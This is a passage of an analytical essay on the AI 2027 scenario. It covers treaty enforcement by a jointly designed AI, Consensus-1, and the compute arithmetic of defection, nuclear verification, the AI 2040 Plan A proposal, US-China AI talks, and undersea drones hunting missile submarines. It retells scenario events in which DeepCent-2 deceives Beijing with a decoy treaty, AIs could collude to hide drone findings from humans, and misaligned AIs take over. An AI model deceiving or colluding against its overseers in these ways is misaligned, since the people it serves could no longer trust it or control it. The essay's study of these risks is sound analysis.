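AI 2027 gives no exact shares and compares the method to a game-theoretic calculation. As an invented example, suppose a war would give Safer-4 a 90 percent chance of winning everything but destroy a tenth of what both AIs want. Safer-4 could then expect 81 percent from fighting and DeepCent-2 could expect 9 percent, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives DeepCent-2 between 9 and 19 percent. China's warheads may increase DeepCent-2's share by making war more destructive, but perhaps not by much, since an AI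 that mainly wants distant stars may not consider ruined cities a large loss.

The AIs also write a public decoy treaty that gives both countries almost everything they want. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, so the Americans know that China's adviser has betrayed it, and they sign anyway. They would have had trouble warning Beijing, because the Chinese wouldn't trust a lie detector built by American AIs, and Chinese AIs could rig one built in China to make the Americans look dishonest.

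### How Consensus-1 enforces the deal

The two AIs don't trust each other, so they jointly design Consensus-1, an AI whose first priority is to enforce the treaty, ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. Both countries will replace their old chips with these, and international monitors will confirm that each is doing so. The same AI and chips enforce both the public treaty and the secret one.

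The chip replacement begins in August 2028 and takes several months. Chip factories convert to the new design, and both countries upgrade their datacenters in steps, so they finish at about the same time and neither gains by pulling out. They can replace the most important chips first, so a country that cheats early on has much to lose. In October the new chips are a significant minority of the total.

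An appendix to AI 2027 on coordination technology explains why the AIs expect this to work. If one government breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30 percent complete, it has to fight both the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already runs Consensus-1 and all of its rival's infrastructure. Either side could easily hide some datacenters, but once most of a country's chips run Consensus-1, the country's own AIs have a duty to find and expose the hidden datacenters.

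According to the appendix, the two sides no longer need trust or goodwill. That may be true of the AIs, but the humans still have to trust whoever designed Consensus-1. Inspecting chips can establish which AI they run but not what goals that AI has. In the race ending, international monitors could check every chip perfectly and everyone would still die in 2030, because both of the AIs that designed Consensus-1 were misaligned.

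According to the appendix, nobody today could build an AI that reliably obeys a treaty, though it would be easy once people had learned to align superintelligences. Current AI testing is far from that point. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, describes testing in both the United States and China as nascent and largely unstandardized.

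### Who could still back out

The appendix's example leaves out the difference in size between the two sides. With a fivefold American advantage in compute, the enforcement argument works differently for each country. The arithmetic below isn't from AI 2027 and uses compute as a stand-in for all kinds of power.

Give the United States 5 units of power and China 1, and let *f* be the fraction of its chips that each country has replaced. If the United States breaks the treaty, it keeps the 5(1 − *f*) units it hasn't converted. Its opponents are the 5*f* units in America that now run Consensus-1, plus all of China. The United States outweighs them as long as

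5(1 − *f*) > 5*f* + 1,

which means until *f* reaches 40 percent. If China breaks the treaty, it has 1 − *f* units against *f* + 5, so it is weaker from the first day.

| Chips replaced in each country | If the US breaks the treaty: US vs. opponents | If China breaks the treaty: China vs. opponents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 vs. 1 | 1 vs. 5 |
| 20% | 4 vs. 2 | 0.8 vs. 5.2 |
| 30% | 3.5 vs. 2.5 | 0.7 vs. 5.3 |
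| 40% | 3 vs. 3 | 0.6 vs. 5.4 |
| 60% | 2 vs. 4 | 0.4 vs. 5.6 |

At the appendix's figure of 30 percent, the United States could still break the treaty and expect to win, so the exchange constrains the weaker side before it constrains the United States.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact ratio. If one country has *r* times the power of the other, it outweighs its opponents until *f* reaches (*r* − 1)/(2*r*). This threshold is zero for two equal countries and 43 percent for a ratio of 7 to 1, which is roughly the ratio if all American compute is counted, not just OpenBrain's. The threshold never goes above 50 percent, so once more than half of a country's chips run Consensus-1, no advantage over its rival is large enough to make defection safe. This fits AI 2027's claim that a supermajority of chips would secure the deal.

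The United States could close the gap by replacing 40 percent of its chips before China replaced any. This would give China no opening, since it would still have 1 unit against 5. Moving in step leaves the stronger country free to change its mind for longer, even though it looks fair. If the whole exchange took six months at a steady pace, the United States would reach 40 percent in the middle of October, a few weeks before its presidential election.

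The White House has good reasons to keep the bargain during those weeks. It knows the secret terms, which are very favorable, and the treaty is popular. The Vice President, who is running for President, has risen in the polls since the treaty was announced. DeepCent-2 has to accept the risk that the White House will back out, because waiting would worsen its position. If the White House did back out before the 40 percent mark, Consensus-1 would be too weak to stop it, and China would have to rely on the old threat of nuclear retaliation.

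The most doubtful assumption in the arithmetic is that compute equals power. Suppose only half of each country's power runs on replaceable chips, and the other half is soldiers, ships and missiles under human control. The United States would then have to replace 80 percent of its chips to convert 40 percent of its total power. If chips accounted for less than 40 percent of its power, it could replace all of them and still be strong enough to break the treaty. The enforcement argument therefore works only if AIs hold a large share of real military power by late 2028. The robot army of May 2028 was too small for that, and AI 2027 doesn't say how much it had grown by October.

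### The weapons outside the treaty

AI 2027 mentions no limits on warheads, launchers or interceptors, and no rules about submarines. By September the arms buildup has slowed, but nothing suggests that either country has given up existing weapons. The public treaty might well contain nuclear clauses that the story omits for lack of space, since superintelligences writing a peace treaty would be unlikely to overlook warheads. But the only enforcement the story describes is replacing chips.

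Nuclear forces under human launch authority don't depend on those chips and would work the same after datacenters installed them. Missile crews take orders from a President or a Central Military Commission, and Consensus-1 has no control over them unless someone has connected it to the chain of command. That may have happened in China, where DeepCent-2 is integrated into the military by June 2028, though AI 2027 doesn't say which parts of it. If DeepCent-2 had a role in nuclear command, Consensus-1 would presumably inherit it and could refuse to pass on an order that broke the treaty.

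Without that connection, Consensus-1 could act only after the launch, or perhaps earlier if it detected preparations. Its threat is that a government attacking the other country must first win a civil war against its own infrastructure. That should deter a war fought with robots and factories, which would take months to win. It may do less to deter a nuclear strike, because an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour.

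Leaving missiles out of the treaty helps China in one way, since its arsenal is the only protection that the exchange of chips doesn't gradually take away. But it also means that two governments with thousands of warheads between them depend on an enforcer that may not control any of those warheads. China's AIs go on to help overthrow the Chinese government in 2030.

### How nuclear treaties count weapons

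Under New START, two governments that distrusted each other could keep track of each other's missiles without AI. Twice a year, each side sent the other a full list of its missiles, launchers and bombers, base by base, with an identifying number for every missile. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. Each side did the rest of its monitoring by satellite. Neither side had to reveal where its submarines were at sea.

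Copying New START's main limit would do little to constrain China. The limit didn't count warheads in storage, where China keeps nearly all of its own, so China could have signed in 2026 without removing any. An effective treaty would have to cover stored warheads, and inspectors would need to enter storage sites that no arms control inspector has visited.

China would also risk more by disclosing its nuclear forces. Its mobile launchers survive by being hard to find, and a list of their bases and tunnels would help an attacker plan a first strike. The United States could publish the location of every silo without much risk, because its submarines would survive anyway. A neutral AI might help. Consensus-1 could, in principle, count China's launchers and give Washington only the total. But China's generals would have to trust it to keep the locations secret, and in the slowdown ending they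 would be wrong to do so, because DeepCent-2 helped to design it.

### How well could anyone check the chips?

Another appendix to AI 2027 compares ways of verifying an AI agreement. The simplest is for both countries to switch off their AI chips and let inspectors confirm it. Each would assume that the other had kept a few hidden clusters. A cluster with 5 percent of a country's former compute could do research only about 5 percent as fast, which might be tolerable for a while, but over the years the country better at hiding compute would gain an advantage. The United States also starts with five times as many chips as China, so it would only have to hide a fifth of its own to match China's entire supply.

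The option the AIs favor keeps the chips running. Each country registers its advanced chips with the other and lets the other help design a secure box around each one. The box reports what the chip is doing and can stop it from breaking the rules, and inspectors check the boxes for tampering. Spies and satellites would add some evidence, though the appendix rates them as the easiest method to fool. The appendix also discusses AI-powered lie detectors, which politicians might not want because the detectors would make it harder to lie.

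The AI Futures Project returned to this problem in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, a second long scenario that, unlike AI 2027, is a recommendation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is a useful short account of its verification scheme, in which Scott Alexander gives his own view of a plan he contributed to but didn't co-author. Few companies can design AI chips and few factories can make them, so the United States and China could take joint control of the supply. Inspectors would trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power needs of large datacenters, and the project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent. Those chips would move to licensed datacenters that the other side could audit.

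That is more specific than the 2025 appendix, but much of the equipment is unfinished. Astral Codex Ten puts the monitoring technology one to two years away. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives priority to retrofits that would let existing chips run finished models but not train new ones. Some of this work has begun, but more is needed. The same list includes ways to audit an AI without exposing private data and, again, lie detectors. In AI 2027, both countries have verification technology in development by December 2027, so the real engineering would have to move quickly to match that timeline.

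Even finished devices would help only while dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. The appendix's argument that small secret datacenters can't compete with big monitored ones depends on this. Alexander accepts that countries that don't trust each other can't make a deal once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement considered this the plan's main weakness and wanted legal limits on publishing AI research. A reply pointed out that the plan already tries to slow algorithmic progress. Another reader asked what would happen if both governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, since each could then run superintelligences that the other couldn't detect.

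For now, though, chips are easier to verify than warheads. The project calculates that a rival using the missing 1.5 percent of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research rapidly speeds itself up. If inspectors missed 1.5 percent of China's warheads, China would still have nine, each able to destroy a city immediately. Nine hidden warheads would matter little under a treaty that allowed China 600, but a great deal under one that allowed none. A nuclear treaty could therefore work with imperfect inspections if it left both countries with sizable arsenals.

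### What Plan A would do instead

In *Plan A*, people make the deal themselves, before superintelligence exists. The United States and China agree on a joint system of regulation in the late 2020s, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In *Executive summary*, a digest of the plan by the blogger hardlyworking1, each country declares its compute, and then the whole world pauses new training runs. After a long negotiation, training resumes under rules that require leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

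According to Astral Codex Ten, China would agree for some of the reasons it wants a slowdown in AI 2027, since it is losing the race and an enforced tie would improve its position. Both countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and spend years on alignment. China would get much better terms than in the slowdown ending, where it signs a treaty that its own adviser has secretly undermined.

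The plan also deals with the industrial race that produces the robot armies of AI 2027. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the ratio of the American economy to China's would grow about ninefold in ten years. Both countries would therefore restrict AI-driven growth to special economic zones that each could monitor. These limits could help keep nuclear forces survivable, because neither country could build a huge force of interceptors or undersea drones without the other noticing.

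To discourage cheating, the plan proposes what its supporters and critics call mutually assured compute destruction. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo explained that the world will build many more chips during the agreement, so if the agreement collapsed, a new race would go faster than the old one. He wants both countries to be able to destroy the datacenters built since the deal, which would return them roughly to where they started. Each might build datacenters in a third country, where the other could destroy them without attacking its rival's homeland.

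In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman thinks this could make a crisis worse. Nuclear retaliatory forces are designed to survive an attack, but these datacenters would be deliberately easy to destroy. A government that feared losing them might act first or react to a false alarm. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia, two of the proposed hosts, as convenient locations rather than countries with their own wishes.

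The comparison with nuclear forces needs some care, because Cold War deterrence was fairly stable with exposed cities and hidden submarines. In Plan A, datacenters take the place of the cities, and each side's means of destroying them, such as a remote switch or a missile, has to survive. Friedman's worry still applies, because a government about to lose a datacenter could first use it to train a forbidden AI or launch a cyberattack, which it couldn't do with a city.

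Someone also has to decide whether a party has cheated. According to the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A is only half of a deal because it covers compute visibility and mutual destruction in detail but includes no decision procedures. The slowdown ending avoids this problem by leaving all judgments about cheating to Consensus-1. If two governments made these judgments themselves, they would have to settle ambiguous cases by arguing about them in a commission, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

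Plan A eventually addresses control of nuclear missiles. Alexander notes that New START and its predecessors lasted for decades but still collapsed, and he cites this as a reason to finish the hard work within a decade or two. Around 2040, once people are very certain that their AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over a few potentially catastrophic decisions. Human leaders still make policy, but if one of them attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear weapons for no reason, the AI that controls the missiles refuses.

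This would close the gap that the slowdown ending leaves open, but it complicates deterrence. If an AI always refused to launch, its country's arsenal would be useless as a threat. An AI that would retaliate after an attack would preserve the threat, but people would have to build an aligned AI willing to destroy cities. Neither problem would matter much if both countries could prove that their AIs would never strike first, because they would then need deterrence only against countries outside the arrangement.

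Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry roughly a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

### Where the real talks stand

Washington and Beijing have started talking about AI, on a much smaller scale than in the scenario. Their first official dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to Singer, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. By May 2026 he thought talks were more likely to succeed, since China had begun to invest more in AI safety. He recommended limiting them to how to test models and opposed trading chips for safety commitments.

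In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to warn each other directly of serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

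Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Their dispute over advanced chips continued. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

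The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a fuller wording, that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions." Xinhua's more general account, also in Rediff, says Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The new understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which was that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither Trump nor Xi has announced a way to check it, and an inspector would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had made a decision or just approved one made by an AI.

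An incident channel and an exchange of testing methods fall far short of a treaty that limits compute. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963 but didn't limit their missiles until 1972. AI 2027 allows less than a year between the diplomats' first sketch of a treaty and its signing, which is possible only because superintelligences negotiate it. The Shenzhen principle would also rule out this treaty, since Consensus-1 has to be free to use force against a government that orders it to stop.

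## Could undersea drones take away the submarines' second strike?

The race ending of AI 2027 makes only one explicit claim about destroying a nuclear force before it can retaliate. The claim is in a footnote that lists what Agent-5 might offer the US military in 2028. The first item is undersea drones that find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, "ready to attack in unison to neutralize a second-strike". According to the footnote, this might take a few thousand drones. It isn't clear that anyone builds them, because they don't appear among the new weapons that both countries have in 2029.

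Agent-5 presents the whole list as protection against China, and the drones do have a defensive use. James Fanell, a retired naval intelligence officer, told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy should follow every Chinese missile submarine on patrol, closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch (quoted in Stefanick, 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). But a drone that could stop a launch could also help start a war, and a Chinese admiral who found one couldn't tell which use the Americans intended.

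China has much less to lose from such drones than the United States. Sinking all six Chinese missile submarines would remove about 12 percent of China's warheads and leave its mobile launchers intact, whereas American submarines carry more than half of the deployed American warheads. If the Chinese AIs offered Beijing the same weapon, it could do far more harm to the American arsenal.

AI 2027 doesn't explain how the drones would work. They would have to detect a submarine, tell it apart from everything else in the sea, follow it, stay in contact with a commander, and strike at the same moment as the other drones.

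### Detecting and identifying a submarine

Radio waves and light fade quickly in seawater, but sound can travel a long way, so navies hunt submarines mainly by listening. Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without revealing the listener's position. In the simplest case, sound intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a submarine that emits a hundredth as much sound power can be heard from only a tenth as far away.

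Background noise in the sea matters just as much. According to Stefanick, it can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer in the deep central part of the South China Sea. By the same simple rule, that could change a sonar's range tenfold even if the submarine stayed the same.

Stefanick also cites Chinese estimates for the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 kilometers wide between the East China Sea and the Pacific. They suggest that an American sonar array towed behind a ship would detect a slow Chinese submarine at 1 to 6 kilometers and a fast one at 3 to 49. A large array on the seabed would detect the slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometers and the fast one at 50 to 90. A small drone can't carry a long array, so it would probably do no better than the towed one. Against the quietest submarines, even a few kilometers may be optimistic. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided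 in the Atlantic, apparently without detecting each other.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a submarine that makes hardly any noise. But the echo has to travel back to the sender, so the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the sender can hear the echo. A drone that used active sonar would therefore warn its target.

Any sensor also produces false alarms. Suppose each of 3,000 drones makes 100,000 judgments a day about whether it is hearing a submarine, and wrongly reports one once in every 100,000 judgments. The fleet would still report 3,000 submarines a day that weren't there. Less sensitive drones would make fewer false reports but miss more of the real submarines, which are rare and faint.

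AI should help here, since better software can extract more from the same recordings, but it can't extract information they don't contain. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that once false alarms become dense enough, a tracking program can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. A superintelligence facing that many false alarms would need more sensors or closer ones.

The defender can use decoys to create false alarms. The simplest decoy plays a recording of a real submarine. Shallow water makes the two harder to tell apart because it filters out the high frequencies that would help distinguish them. Russia's Surrogat, a large underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometers, can imitate a submarine to mislead pursuers.

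Methods that don't use sound have short ranges or need good conditions. A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and an instrument can detect the distortion from about a kilometer away. The distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so detecting it at 10 kilometers would take an instrument 1,000 times as sensitive, and decoys would fool it more easily. Some researchers claim quantum sensors could detect the distortion from 6 kilometers. Satellites can look for submarines with lasers, but clouds block the light. They can also use radar to look for a wake's effect on the surface, but a deep, slow submarine disturbs the surface very little.

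### Staying with it

Missile submarines stay on patrol for months, and a drone would have to follow one for as long as the drone's owner wanted the option of attacking. Passive sonar gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. A single drone would have to work out the distance by moving around and comparing directions, which is difficult if it can't outrun the submarine. Several drones could compare directions from different places, but the submarine might hear them exchanging signals.

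A small vehicle also runs out of energy. Researchers at China's Dalian Naval Academy calculated how far Proteus, a large American underwater drone, could go with an improved hydrogen-oxygen power supply. At 9.3 kilometers per hour, it could travel 2,780 kilometers in about twelve days. At 19 kilometers per hour, or roughly 10 knots, it could travel only 560 kilometers before running out of energy in 30 hours. To follow a submarine through a 75-day patrol, it would need about six times as much energy at the lower speed and sixty times as much at the higher one. A nuclear submarine can keep up 10 knots for months, although it makes more noise than at very low speed.

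If the drone loses contact, the area it has to search grows with the square of the time. A submarine moving at 10 knots can be up to 10 nautical miles away after an hour, somewhere in a circle of about 314 square nautical miles. After 24 hours, it can be up to 240 nautical miles away, and the circle covers

π × 240² ≈ 181,000 square nautical miles,

or about 620,000 square kilometers, which is larger than France.

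Finding it again is partly a matter of luck, because a moving submarine can wander into water that the searchers have already covered. The standard formula for a random search gives the chance of success after time *t* as

*P* = 1 − e^(−*nwvt*/*A*),

where *n* is the number of searchers, *w* the width of the strip each one can hear, *v* their speed and *A* the area. Reaching a 95 percent chance takes about three times as long as covering the whole area once, and reaching 99 percent takes more than four times as long.

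Stefanick gives an example with an area of almost the same size, in which two American attack submarines search 600,000 square kilometers for one missile submarine. They move at 10 kilometers per hour, never raise a false alarm, and hear everything within 10 kilometers. They need 63 days to cover the area once and about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding the submarine.

Drones could make up for this with numbers. At the same speed and hearing range, about 390 of them would have a 95 percent chance of finding the submarine within a day. With a hearing range of only 1 kilometer, they would need about 3,900. Both figures are optimistic because they assume the drones are already spread across the area and ignore the submarine's movement outward during the search. Still, they suggest that a few thousand drones might be enough to regain contact with several noisy submarines but not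 with one very quiet one.

Each drone would run down within days, so another would have to take over the trail, and nobody could know in advance where the submarine would be. Stefanick assumes that a drone can signal to its replacement over 10 kilometers, which he considers generous because the submarine could probably hear such a loud signal. Covering the 10 million square kilometers of American patrol area with one drone every 10 kilometers would take about 100,000 drones, not counting those in transit or under repair. If there were only 3,000, they would be about 58 kilometers apart. The Chinese patrol areas cover about 3 million square kilometers and would take about 30,000 drones at 10-kilometer spacing.

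A better design might need fewer drones. Every submarine leaves from a known base, so drones could wait outside instead of searching for it, and ships could bring fresh drones to take over a trail. Small nuclear reactors would solve the energy problem, but Stefanick expects that drones with quiet reactors would approach attack submarines in size and cost. The United States has about 50 attack submarines. Building a few thousand drones of that size in about a year would require the robot economy of the race ending, and perhaps a larger one than AI 2027 implies.

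### Striking together

The drones have to attack at nearly the same time because any submarine that survives the initial attack might retaliate. Sending them the order is the easier part, since navies already send short messages to their own submarines by very low frequency radio, which reaches some tens of meters below the surface. The drones could also carry clocks and attack at a preset time, but then a commander might be unable to call them off.

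Getting reports back from the drones is harder. Suppose each of eight trails is intact 90 percent of the time, and breaks in the trails are independent. All eight are then intact 43 percent of the time. An attacker could wait for such a moment, but would need frequent reports from the drones to recognize it. The drones can't reply by very low frequency radio, which needs enormous transmitters. Sound takes about 11 minutes to cover 1,000 kilometers, and the enemy can hear it too. A drone could surface to use a satellite, but it might lose the submarine or reveal itself.

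If detecting, identifying, following, communicating and hitting each work 99 percent of the time, the chance of destroying one submarine is 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. If the results for different submarines are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is the chance for one raised to the power of the number at sea.

| Submarines at sea | Chance of destroying each | Chance of destroying all |
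|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% | 66% |
| 8 | 99% | 92% |
| 2 | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 99% | 98% |

If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each of eight submarines, at least one will survive in about a third of attacks. American submarines carry an average of about 80 warheads each, so one survivor could destroy dozens of cities. To have a 95 percent chance of sinking all eight, the attacker would need a 99.4 percent chance against each.

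A small fleet is more exposed because the attacker must succeed against fewer submarines and can send more drones after each one. An attacker with 3,000 drones could send 375 after each of eight submarines, or 1,500 after each of two. Submarines in port are even easier to find, because a satellite can locate them without drones. All six of China's were in port on one day in March 2026. A Chinese submarine that survived would carry only about 12 warheads.

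These figures change if the failures have a common cause. All the drones might run the same software, rely on the same recordings, or follow the same decoy. In the extreme case, a single flaw makes all the drones fail together 5 percent of the time, and otherwise they all succeed. Each submarine still has a 95 percent chance of being sunk, but the chance of sinking all eight rises from 66 to 95 percent. In the other 5 percent of cases, all eight survive with about 650 warheads. With independent failures, all eight would survive only about once in 25 billion attacks.

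The average number of surviving submarines is 0.4 whether failures are linked or independent. An attacker who couldn't accept even one surviving submarine would prefer linked failures, while one who could absorb a strike from one submarine but not from eight would prefer independent failures. Neither attacker could be sure which kind to expect. Linked failures can also hurt the defender. For example, a noisy pump could give away every submarine of the same class.

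### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

During part of the Cold War, American attack submarines were much quieter than Soviet missile submarines and often followed them on patrol. David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." The Soviet Union still had its land-based missiles, with 1,398 silos in the early 1980s, so losing its submarines wouldn't have disarmed it.

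Soviet and later Russian submarines became quieter. They also withdrew to bastions, which are defended waters near home where aircraft, ships and other submarines can threaten anything that follows them. China's submarines now operate in much the same way. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain the advantage it once had. The United States also has far fewer attack submarines than in 1985, when it had 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific.

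Other researchers expect AI and cheap sensors to bring transparency back, this time for more than one country. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, argues that submarines will no longer move unseen. He thinks it could happen by the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times. The same report describes Chinese articles, possibly approved by the state, which claim that an AI system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 percent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, reply that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds. The Chinese figure implies the same 95 percent chance of destroying each submarine as in the table. Even if it is right, an attack on eight submarines would leave at least one survivor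 about a third of the time.

OpenAI's Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, imagine a larger change, in which AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast by 2030, so that the field advances by a century in the following decade. The US Navy would still be waiting to deploy the last of its twelve new Columbia-class submarines. They point to AI research on superconductors, which could make sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, and to denser batteries for drones. These would help with range and endurance, two of the hardest problems. But they stress that no superconductor breakthrough has been confirmed, and they call the scenario an illustration, not a forecast. The scenario also speeds up only the sensors, and equally fast progress in quieting and decoys might cancel much of the gain.

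The most recent academic assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), is more skeptical. Of the technologies in this debate, including quantum sensors and satellites, he found that only AI processing of passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Warmer water may even help submarines hide. According to modeling in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), climate change is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas studied.

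Stefanick's case for the submarines depends less on any particular sensor than on his argument that the defender can use the same technology more cheaply, because sensors, mines and drones are easier to maintain near home. A hunter also risks being found every hour it searches. If the defender's sensors find hunters at three times the rate at which hunters find submarines, the chance that a given hunter is found before it finds a submarine is 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. A submarine that is already being followed can lead its follower past friendly sensors, a practice that Cold War analysts called delousing.

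China is building the kind of network this argument requires. In 2017 it announced plans to spend more than 2 billion renminbi (about $300 million) over five years on underwater surveillance in the South and East China Seas. Small Wars Journal describes a Transparent Ocean Initiative that tracks submarines in the South China Sea with sensors from the seabed to space. In testimony to a congressional commission, *China's Undersea Strategy*, Michael Horowitz (2026) calls China's undersea expansion arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. These sensors could protect Chinese submarines and endanger American attack submarines near China. But they don't reach most of the American missile submarines' patrol areas, which cover tens of millions of square kilometers.

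The skeptics assume that both sides' technology improves at similar rates. In the race ending, one side's AI is well ahead, and Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that such a lead could decide the contest. Defenders would find countermeasures, but the country with better AI would find ways around them faster. He estimates that a country with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to develop a usable first strike. His scenario assumes AI that isn't necessarily superintelligent, so Agent-5 might be quicker, but it would have to finish within the year or so that the arms buildup lasts.

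Faster thinking doesn't shorten a patrol, though. Suppose a navy wants to be 95 percent confident that its drones can follow a submarine through at least 95 percent of patrols. It would need 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 percent. Eight submarines on 75-day patrols make about 39 patrols a year, so the trial would take about a year and a half. It would take longer against China's smaller fleet. The navy could save time by testing shorter trails or practicing on its own submarines, but its own submarines sound different from the enemy's and their captains use different tactics.

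Nobody can rehearse the final attack on the real enemy fleet, as the political scientist James Fearon points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He adds that a defender can use decoys, move at random and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Delaney likewise thinks, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, that it may be very hard even for an early superintelligence to disable a whole arsenal before the other side notices.

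The drones in AI 2027 are therefore most believable against China's submarines, which are few, relatively noisy and often in port, and whose loss would matter least. Against American submarines in the open ocean, the drones would need a breakthrough in detection range or endurance, probably both. Nobody can rule out a superintelligence making such a breakthrough, but a few thousand drones with today's physical capabilities and somewhat better software wouldn't be enough.

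### Could either side hide the drones?

Building the drones in secret might not be difficult. The special economic zones produce a million robots a month, so even if one drone took as much factory capacity as a hundred robots, they could build 3,000 drones in about nine days. Satellite images might not distinguish a drone factory from the many other busy factories in the zone.

Operations at sea would be harder to keep secret. If each drone ran for twelve days between refuelings, a fleet of 3,000 would need about 250 refuelings a day, from ships or seabed stations. Drones also break down, wash ashore and get caught in fishing nets. If the other side had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding any given drone in a given month, it would still have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the 3,000 within a year. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone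 in the South China Sea and returned it five days later. That drone was collecting ocean data, and the United States had made no great effort to hide it.

In the race ending, the humans might not hear about such a find. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 could explain away a strange sonar contact, or tell each other where their drones were. They would have more trouble hiding a drone if a fishing crew hauled it aboard and posted a video.

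Pimpale notes that an attacker could also display its new weapons and hope that its rival gives in without a fight. The rival would then know what it had to counter. Hiding the weapons preserves surprise, but a single spy or captured drone could ruin the plan, and the attacker gains nothing from secrecy unless it starts a nuclear war.

A government that found drones following its submarines would probably start by getting rid of the drones. It could sweep the waters outside its bases, send escorts with the submarines and release decoys. It could destroy the drones without killing anyone, and their owner might not want to claim them. It could also send more submarines to sea. If all twelve operational American submarines were on patrol, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of sinking each one would have only a 54 percent chance of sinking them all.

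The hunter would notice these steps as its contacts disappeared. If its leaders had come to rely on the drones for protection, they might feel pressure to use the drones while they still worked. The country that found the drones would wonder how many it had missed. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about a weapon, so the fear of a disarming strike could lead to a preventive attack even if the strike was never possible. Drones that could actually sink only half of a fleet might cause as much alarm as ones that could sink all of it.

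## Could interceptors, surveillance and cyberattack take away the rest?

Submarines are only one part of each arsenal. To disarm China, the United States would also have to destroy about 343 silos, 132 mobile launchers and 20 bombers, or stop whatever they fired. Besides undersea drones, AI 2027 mentions smuggled attack drones, AI analysis of intelligence, new interceptors, and cyberattacks that could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless", but it doesn't specify which nuclear forces each would be used against.

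### Drones near the bases

Ukraine has already used something close to the scenario's smuggled drones. In June 2025, it hid 117 small drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and launched them at parked bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and perhaps 10 of those destroyed. The drones in the scenario fly without a radio signal, so jamming their control link wouldn't stop them.

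Bombers are the obvious target because they stand in the open at a few airfields. The United States keeps about 300 warheads at its bomber bases, roughly a sixth of its deployed total. China has only about 20 warheads for its bombers, so it would lose little. Mobile launchers are also vulnerable in their garrisons, where a drone could wreck the tires or the missile. Once the launchers disperse, an attacker has to find them before it can use short-range drones against them.

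Silos are much harder targets for smuggled drones, because a drone small enough to smuggle carries at most a few kilograms of explosive and silo lids are built to survive a nuclear near miss. In his list of arguments that deterrence would outlast superintelligence, Delaney considers miniature drones that would only jam the launch mechanisms with small explosions. The drones would probably miss some silos, which could leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Crews could also clear a jammed lid, so the attacker would have to follow up quickly with missiles.

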